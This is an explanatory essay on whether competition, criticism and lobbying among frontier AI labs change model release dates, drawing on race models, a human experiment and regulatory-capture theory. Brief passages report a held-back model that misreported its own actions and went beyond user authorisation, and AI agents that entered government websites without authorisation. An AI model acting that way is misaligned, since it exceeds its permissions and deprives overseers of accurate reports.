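# Competition between frontier AI labs, and whether rivals' criticism and political influence change when models are released

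## How a model reaches the public, and how a rival could change the date

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop some of the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and political influence, and they accuse one another of using safety warnings, lobbying and private contacts with officials to slow competitors down. A powerful model's release date affects who can use it first and how long people have to look for faults in it beforehand. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether rivals change these dates.

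### The competitors

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the competing Muse models, and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Cohere, in Toronto, and Mistral, in Paris, are far smaller and sell mostly to businesses and governments. Several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models, so the developer can't withdraw a model once it is published. Amazon invested early in Anthropic, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service Bedrock, and also builds its own models.

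The lead among frontier AI labs changes quickly. According to the Axios article *AI's endless game of thrones*, OpenAI led until the autumn of 2025, followed by Google and then, by spring 2026, Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. OpenAI then quickly returned to the top ranks with GPT-5.5. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. Because customers can switch, a delay of even a few weeks could be expensive for a lab, and a competitor could gain by causing one.

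### From finished training to launch

Training does not end on a particular day. OpenAI noted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. At some point the lab decides it has a candidate for release. Its staff may start using the model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each.

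Internal testing follows the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff test for risks that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control, and use three tiers to rate how much a model could contribute to each. The top tier for cyberattacks, for example, includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The tests only measure proxies for such abilities, so OpenAI also weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same results justify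 delaying a launch.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had got worse on two internal tests, according to the Yicai reporter 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*. It did not always accurately report what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task beyond what the user had authorised.

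OpenAI and Anthropic also have outsiders test their models, though OpenAI's framework makes this optional. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and its findings matched the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring on site.

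The US government also tests models before release, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that labs give it versions with weaker guardrails.

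On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set a voluntary testing period of at most 30 days for AI models. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, The Next Web reported in *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. PBS, in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described the final period as up to a month before public release. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, read it more narrowly: the government gets access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The order also states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

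At this point a release date can move for reasons that have little to do with the model. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI plan, according to the Axios article *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Models could easily end up waiting for an agency that short of money.

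Test results determine which safeguards a lab has to build. OpenAI requires them before launch for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for a "Critical" one. It first rated a model Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, according to *Path to Astra*. Much of the work goes into classifiers, filters that should block dangerous requests and let harmless ones through. They also have to withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Engineers could always use more time for this, but a lab doesn't have to delay the launch. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests while it kept improving them. Pressure on a lab may therefore change what a model refuses to do without changing its launch date.

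At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's rules forbid deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. But if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, on conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change.

Anthropic has made a similar allowance. Its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's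 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes the measures the company expects to take regardless of its rivals from those it will take only if it is confident that other developers are doing the same. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

A model's launch may come in parts. In a restricted release, a lab gives the model only to selected organisations, by its own choice or at a government's request. In a general release, any customer or member of the public can use it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anyone who says that a rival delayed a model like this needs to specify which version was delayed and for which users.

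Labs choose a release day mainly for commercial reasons. A lab may lack the chips to serve a rush of new users, want to avoid a competitor's announcement, or need something to launch at its developer conference. Politics can also affect the date. Axios reported that in summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both negotiated with the government before widely releasing their strongest models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process productive. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, so it is unclear whether officials could have stopped the launch.

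### What a rival can do

A rival has no control over another lab's test programme. It has to influence somebody who can change the date, and it has several ways to try:

- Launching first. A competing product may lead a lab to hurry, or to wait until it has something better.
- Public criticism. Executives and researchers attack a competitor's safety record, products or motives in interviews, posts and advertisements.
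- A private warning to officials. A company reports a fault in a competitor's model to the government, as Amazon did before the June 2026 export-control order (a rule that requires a licence for supply to foreign countries or nationals) that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.
- Lobbying. Companies ask legislators and agencies for rules, and some rules burden competitors more than the company that asks, an advantage that economists call raising rivals' costs.
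- Election money. Companies and their executives fund campaigns, often through super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.
- Lawsuits. A company asks a court for damages, or for an order that restrains a competitor.
- Refusing access. A lab or cloud company stops a competitor from using its models or services.

Competing launches and election spending work at very different speeds. Managers at the other lab can learn of a launch the same morning. Election spending can affect a model only after voters, a legislature and usually an agency have acted, and by then the model in question may be two generations old.

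### When a rival has changed a date

A claim that one lab delayed another, or hurried it, has three links, and it fails if any of them breaks:

1. The rival acted.
2. Someone with power over the release responded to that act.
3. The date changed from what it would have been.

A lab's executives, a government agency, a court or a cloud company may have power over a release. Whoever has that power must have acted because of what the rival did, not just soon afterwards. The comparison in the third link is with the date the model would otherwise have come out, which may differ from the date the lab had planned.

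Alder and Birch are two invented labs. Alder plans to launch a model on 1 March. In early February its engineers find that the model's biology filter does not work and estimate that repairs will take until 29 March. They tell nobody outside the lab. On 15 February Birch, which has early access as a customer, warns an official that it has found a jailbreak. The official asks Alder to wait until 20 March while the government runs tests, and Alder agrees. The model comes out on 29 March. A newspaper that knew only about the warning, the government request and the four-week delay might reasonably blame Birch. But the broken filter would have delayed the model until 29 March anyway, so the warning did not change the date. If the official had asked Alder to wait until 15 April, the launch would have been 45 days late, but the warning would have caused only 17 of those days.

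A fourth question is motive. Birch may have feared for the public, wanted Alder's customers, or both. The size of a warning's effect is a poor guide to the intention behind it, because a sincere warning can delay a competitor by months and a malicious one can achieve nothing. Even if Birch had a commercial interest, the jailbreak may have been real.

### Why evidence is scarce

Labs keep their planned launch dates secret. Press reports revealed OpenAI's plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI was holding the model back. Without the October date, outsiders could not have known that the launch had slipped. The accounts still differ a little. Beaumont wrote that the model was delayed, while 吕 described it as both postponed and abandoned.

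Companies also give reasons that flatter them. Jain said that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar" for safety, and the two poor test results make a technical reason credible. But OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI may have had both a failing model and a wish to look responsible that week, and outsiders cannot tell from its statement how much each mattered.

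The reasons vary with the audience, too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that its safety views could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. This warning is weak evidence that anyone has singled the company out, because lawyers list risks in such filings partly to protect against later lawsuits, whether or not the company expects those risks to materialize.

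Much of the remaining evidence comes from unnamed sources. One told Axios that the government might have avoided export controls on Anthropic if it had had an agreed way to grade the severity of jailbreaks. The third link depends on this kind of claim about what would have happened otherwise, but this one rests on a single person whose employer readers do not know. Unnamed sources can be right, but somebody at a delayed lab has an obvious reason to blame a competitor. Documents from before the rival acted, such as an internal schedule or an email naming a launch day, would be much better evidence. Labs seldom publish them, so outsiders may have to wait for a lawsuit to see them.

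## The view that competition sets the date

People who explain release dates by competition don't have the labs' internal schedules, so they rely largely on economic theory. They reason that a lab earns money from a model only while customers prefer it to the alternatives, and the alternatives keep improving. If the lab waits, a rival takes its customers and revenue, and the public is no safer, because the rival sells an equally powerful model anyway. So the lab launches once it would lose more by waiting than it would gain. Criticism may embarrass a lab's executives, but on this view it hardly affects the release date, because it doesn't change their customers or rivals.

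Labs make this argument themselves, as an Anthropic executive did when explaining why the company had dropped its pledge to pause. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the industry objects to restraint on the grounds that a lab that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. Since this argument can excuse almost any launch, a lab's use of it is weak evidence that competition set the date. The formal models are more useful because they specify the conditions under which the argument holds.

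### The race to be first

Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied the idea to AI and added the possibility of disaster. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

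A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has taken an extra risk for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

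s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, an even chance of disaster. With five teams and the same enmity and μ, the chance is 80%. If the two teams have half as much enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. For two hostile teams, the formula gives 67% instead of 50%, because the leader can tell when the runner-up is close and cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

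The model doesn't include release dates. Teams give up safety once, for a single prize, so it explains why a lab might skimp on tests better than why it would launch in March rather than April. Criticism is still relevant, because public attacks make the race more dangerous if they increase enmity between teams, whatever the critics intended. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries.

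### When to launch the next model

Frontier labs compete for customers repeatedly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly labs lose them, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A typical frontier model had lost half its share of revenue twelve weeks after its launch period, and 96% after a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share.

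These figures exaggerate the loss from waiting, so they are weaker support than they seem for the view that a lab can't delay a release. The market grew so fast that the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less on OpenRouter than before. OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than large companies with contracts and carefully tested software.

Zhang and colleagues then built a game in which two identical labs decide when to release. Each month goes as follows:

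1. The best model that either lab could release gets a little better, so the models already on sale fall further behind.
2. Both labs decide, at the same time, whether to release a new model or let the current one age.
3. A lab that releases pays a fixed cost, which covers evaluation, safety work and preparing to serve customers. Its new model is level with the frontier.
4. Customers choose between the two labs and an open-weight alternative, mostly on capability, and each lab earns a profit on its share.

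The researchers looked for an equilibrium, a pair of release policies in which neither lab could do better by changing its own. They compared this with a cartel, which chooses both labs' releases to maximise their joint profit, and a planner, which also counts the benefit to customers. The table gives the number of releases per lab per year.

| Cost of one release (% of annual market revenue) | Cartel | Competing labs | Planner |
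|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 |

The competing labs take turns releasing models and never release in the same month. When costs are between 1% and 3%, the game has no equilibrium of this kind because each lab keeps wanting to change its policy in response to the other's.

Competing labs release only a little more often than a cartel would. At a cost of 0.6%, each releases every three months instead of every four, and at 4%, every eight months instead of about nine. In every row, competition between the labs brings a release forward by roughly a month, which is a modest effect for a theory in which rivals force labs to launch. A cartel would still have to replace its models fairly often, because the open-weight alternative keeps improving.

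The difference between the cartel and the competing labs comes from what economists call business stealing. Suppose Alder, one of the invented labs from earlier, wins a customer from Birch with a slightly better model. Alder counts all the profit from that customer as a gain, although much of it is profit that Birch has lost. This encourages labs to release more often than is best for the industry as a whole.

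But customers benefit from a better model in ways they don't pay for, and a lab has no reason to count that benefit. Zhang and colleagues estimated that business stealing is only about three quarters as large as this unpaid benefit. They concluded that labs invest too little in better models, and in their game the labs also release too rarely. The gap between the planner's release rate and the labs' shrinks if customers care more about price, but even then, at a cost of 0.6%, the planner releases six times a year and the competing labs release four times.

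This conclusion leaves out danger. In the game, nobody can use a new model for a cyberattack, and a release can't harm anyone who isn't a customer or a competitor. A planner who took such harms seriously might want even fewer releases than the cartel would.

The game also suggests that politics can affect release dates more than the competition view usually allows. Safety work is part of the cost of a release, and labs release less often as that cost rises, from six times a year at 0.4% to barely once at 6%. A company that persuaded a government to require expensive tests could therefore delay its rivals' models, and its own. Zhang and colleagues gave both labs the same cost, so their results don't show what happens when a rule raises costs for only one.

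### Shared danger and the racing wedge

Gan modeled how fast labs would develop AI if their research could cause a catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the model's three labs decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

Frontier AI labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win it. A lab that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

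The three labs also share a risk, because a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. A lab that speeds up therefore endangers the other two, but it counts only its own third of the added danger when deciding how fast to go.

Gan then worked out how much safer an extra month of delay would have to make the world before a lab accepted it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. If one rule sets the same pace for all three labs, a month's delay costs them only the interest on later profits, and they accept it for a cut in hazard of 0.25%. A racing lab demands much more:

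N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving early, and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the total is 8.3%, of which 0.25% comes from ordinary discounting, 0.5% from each lab counting only a third of the danger, and 7.5% from the prize. Gan calls the gap between 8.3% and 0.25% the racing wedge.

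When the labs race and use 5% of their computing power for safety, takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75.0%. Requiring each lab to use 25% for safety lowers the risk to 53.6%. The reduction would be larger if the labs didn't respond by raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, which leaves none for customers. Adding a common speed limit lowers the risk to 4.1%. Almost all of that improvement comes from the speed limit, which lowers the risk to 5.8% even when the labs use only 5% for safety.

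These figures depend heavily on what Gan put in:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Same scenario |
| Risk if regulators require safety cases | 40% | Same scenario |
| Number of labs | 3 | Same scenario |
| Computing power for capability research when racing | 50% | Imposed by Gan |
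| Computing power for safety | 5% | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Prize's share of what labs stand to gain | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Scale of the hazard | – | Fitted to the 75% risk |
| Benefit of safety research | – | Fitted to the 40% risk |
| Advantage of arriving early | A year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5 | Fitted so that racing labs choose 50% |

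The 75.0% is therefore an input. Gan also set the strength of the contest to produce the assumed race, so the prize's large role in the racing wedge isn't evidence that real labs care that much about winning. The 53.6% and 4.1% are outputs of the model, but a different starting risk would change them.

It would also change how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. Removing the prize lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. But if the labs already have to count all the danger from their own research, removing the prize accounts for only 39% of that improvement. The average of the two is 65%. When Gan repeated the calculation with a starting risk of 25%, the average fell to 44%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no advantage from arriving early would make the labs choose the assumed pace. The median estimate in surveys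 of AI researchers is 5% to 10%, though the surveys don't cover a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

Gan's result about a single cautious lab is the best support here for the claim that criticism hardly matters. Suppose a critic persuades one lab to adopt the slow pace of the common rule, which almost stops capability research. The other two continue their research, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. That would still be a remarkable achievement for a critic, and the other labs also reduce their research, from 50% of computing power to 35%.

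Theorists also disagree about what makes a race worse. According to Gan's summary of a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can race indefinitely when the danger is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found that competing teams were safest when they knew nothing about each other.

In Gan's model, labs choose how fast to do research without considering income from customers. A lab could finish an AI model quickly and then hold it back for months, so a result about research speed isn't directly a result about release dates. Neither Gan nor Zhang and colleagues included criticism in their models, so their results can't show that criticism has no effect.

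### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. They paired the volunteers and asked each to play a company developing a new technology.

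In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front then won a prize worth £2. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race, and each Unsafe choice made this more likely. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

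Players chose Unsafe about 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people facing a 90% risk would be more careful than people facing 60%, but they found practically no difference (Cohen's d = −0.03). The 10% group, which they added later, was somewhat less careful than the other two (d = 0.34 and 0.32). A player's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict Unsafe choices.

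The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their opponents. After an opponent's Unsafe choice, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high as after a Safe one. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, because two bold players will seem to copy each other even if neither is reacting to the other. In another analysis, which accounted for each pair's general level of boldness, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

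The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

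The experiment also had no group of people playing alone, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from Unsafe paying better.

An obvious objection is that companies may behave differently from volunteers playing for £2, who have no customers, lawyers, regulators or reputation to think about. An Unsafe choice in this game also endangered only the player who made it. Who plays does seem to matter. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up from August 2026, tested frontier language models in the same race and reports that they adopted more extreme policies than people did.

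The best reply is that the game can be informative without resembling a company. It leaves out chip supplies and conferences, which can move a real launch, so it shows more clearly whether people react to a rival. If they react when only £2 is at stake, executives might also do so when billions are.

That reply would be stronger if the researchers had controlled the opponents, for example by having a computer switch to Unsafe at random. Instead, each player's choice depended on everything the pair had done so far, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the patterns as cause and effect. It is also unclear whether companies would react to a rival more or less strongly than the volunteers did. Investors might push a lab to react more strongly, while a board or a legal department might hold it back.

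## The view that labs use safety rules and politics against each other

A lab can get ahead by improving its own models. It can also try to slow its competitors down or raise their costs, which a government can do far more effectively than a lab can. Some critics think much of the talk about AI safety serves this purpose. They say labs exaggerate the dangers and then ask for rules that they can afford to follow but smaller companies can't. Others make the reverse accusation against companies that fight regulation.

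The case for this view begins with the value of a delay. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, explained in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on 26 June that labs earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, so every lost week is expensive. Delaying a competitor by a few weeks may take little effort, perhaps one meeting with an official, which makes the tactic attractive. An accusation that a lab is doing this is also hard to refute, because the lab might give the official the same warning whether or not it was sincere.

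### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares tactics of this kind with predatory pricing, in which a large company cuts its prices until its rivals give up. During predatory pricing, the large company loses money faster than its smaller victim and can only hope to earn it back later. Raising a rival's costs pays immediately, even if the rival stays in business, because the rival then sells less and the company can raise its own price or take the lost sales. The threat is also more believable, since carrying it out may cost the company little and some of the methods are hard to reverse.

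These methods include regulation and persuading suppliers not to deal with a rival. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the company behind it almost nothing. Even a rule that treats everyone alike can have this effect. They cited Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement, which raised small firms' costs more than large firms' because the small firms relied more on labour and the large ones more on machinery.

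Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The small firms accept the market price and produce until one more unit would cost them more than that price. The dominant firm sells to the customers who remain:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the dominant firm's sales, D is total demand at price p, S is what the small firms supply, and a is the action that raises their costs. When their costs go up, the small firms supply less at any given price, so the price rises. The action is profitable if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. With the dominant firm's sales held constant, the increase in price is:

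Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. When the price rises by a dollar, the small firms supply s more units and customers buy d fewer. If s and d are equal, a rule that adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost adds 50 cents to the price. The dominant firm then profits as long as its own average cost rises by less than 50 cents. If customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the price doesn't move and the tactic fails.

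Open-weight models could therefore keep the plan from working, because a lab can't raise its prices much if customers can switch to a cheap alternative that the rule doesn't cover. A rule that also removed open-weight models would be worth far more to the lab.

Salop and Scheffman also found that a cost that falls equally on every firm can increase the whole industry's profits. This requires that barriers keep new firms out, that customers mostly keep buying at the higher price, and that the cost of making one more unit rises by more than the average cost per unit. Customers usually lose from such tactics, but they can gain if the tactic also makes the product more valuable to them, as a safety rule might if it gave businesses good reason to trust AI.

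### A worked example

The cost of safety testing doesn't fit this economic model very well. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the early theory dealt with variable costs, which increase with every unit a firm sells. Testing an AI model costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost like this gives a surviving rival no direct reason to sell less. It helps a large lab mainly by driving small ones out.

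Suppose that Alder, the invented lab from earlier, now has annual sales of $20 billion and campaigns for a rule that would cost every lab $50 million a year. Alder would spend 0.25% of its sales on compliance. A small rival with sales of $200 million would have to spend 25%, so it closes. Alder wins 40% of the rival's sales, or $80 million, and keeps half of that as profit. It has gained $40 million and spent $50 million, so the campaign has lost it $10 million a year. The result depends on how many small rivals leave:

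| Small rivals that leave | Alder's gain ($ million a year) | Cost of the rule | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | +30 |
| 3 | 120 | 50 | +70 |

Alder also has to pay its lobbyists, a cost the table leaves out. The other large labs can gain some of the remaining 60% of the small rivals' sales without lobbying, so each would rather someone else ran the campaign.

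Now suppose legislators exempt developers with sales below $500 million. The three small rivals stay in business and Alder wins none of their customers but still pays for its own compliance, so a profit of $70 million a year becomes a loss of $50 million. If Alder wanted the rule only to get rid of small competitors, it should fight the exemption, or drop the campaign if it can't prevent one.

The exemption doesn't protect a rival of Alder's size. Suppose Alder already runs most of the required tests, so the rule costs it only another $5 million a year. Birch is just as large but has never run them, so it has to spend $50 million and delay its next model by two months while it builds a testing team. Alder can readily accept an exemption for small developers because it doesn't compete with them for the customers it wants. An exemption is therefore good evidence that a rule won't seriously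 harm startups, but it does little to show that the rule's sponsor has no commercial motive.

### Regulatory capture

Salop and Scheffman explained why a company might want rules that burden its rivals, but didn't try to explain why a government would provide them. Stigler gave the best-known answer in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used that phrase in the article.

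Stigler began with the government's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress substitutes or fix prices. He expected established firms to prefer restrictions on new competitors to cash subsidies, because new firms would enter the industry to claim a share of them. He noted that the US aviation regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

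Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little for the question to be worth studying. In the summary by ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, producers are a compact, well-informed and organised group, while consumers are ignorant and unorganised. On this theory, a handful of frontier labs should usually win political disputes against their millions of customers.

Stigler tested his theory on trucks. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds. If it served two or more, and so competed with the railway, it could carry only 7,000. Stigler then compared weight limits across 48 states and found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer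 distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

Concern for the public could also explain the finding about roads. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, so a legislature that cared only about the public would also have set lower weight limits where roads were poor. Stigler included road quality for this reason. His results suggest that the railways influenced the limits, but the limits may still have protected the roads. An AI company could likewise profit from a rule that the public needs.

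Stigler also thought that politics gives small firms more influence than they have in the market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers is the kind of measure his theory predicts, and it makes regulation a less reliable way for large labs to hold back rivals.

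A later essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler claimed too much, and AI is a good reason to be careful with his theory. The theory works best when everyone in an industry wants the same thing. AI labs, chipmakers and investors often want opposite things, and a government can't do what all of them ask.

### The accusations against Anthropic

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar". On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where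 AI was heading.

Sacks has repeated the charge since. In August, Fortune (2026) explained it as the claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. In December, Sacks also described a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei had proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one.

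Sacks claims that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, that the rules it supports hurt startups, and that it planned this. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. Anthropic's staff might exaggerate because they are frightened, and a well-meant rule can still bankrupt a startup.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). His most useful argument, as The Decoder reported it, was that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, covered only companies making more than $500 million. If so, the law would be a strange way to attack startups, for the same reason that Alder loses money once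 small developers are exempt. The threshold isn't evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to burden its larger competitors.

Sacks made a better argument in September 2026, when he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). A lab that believes its research is dangerous can stop. It could reply that its competitors would carry on, and in Gan's model of the race between labs, one cautious lab achieves only about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. An agreement between the labs might also break competition law. But a quarter is a lot if the danger is catastrophe, so the reply better explains why a lab would prefer a common rule than why it would do nothing without one.

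Suspicion of the labs extends beyond the Trump administration. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also opposed leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in December. This fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic is plotting against the other two, and better with the theory that the largest labs would all profit from rules that keep everyone else out.

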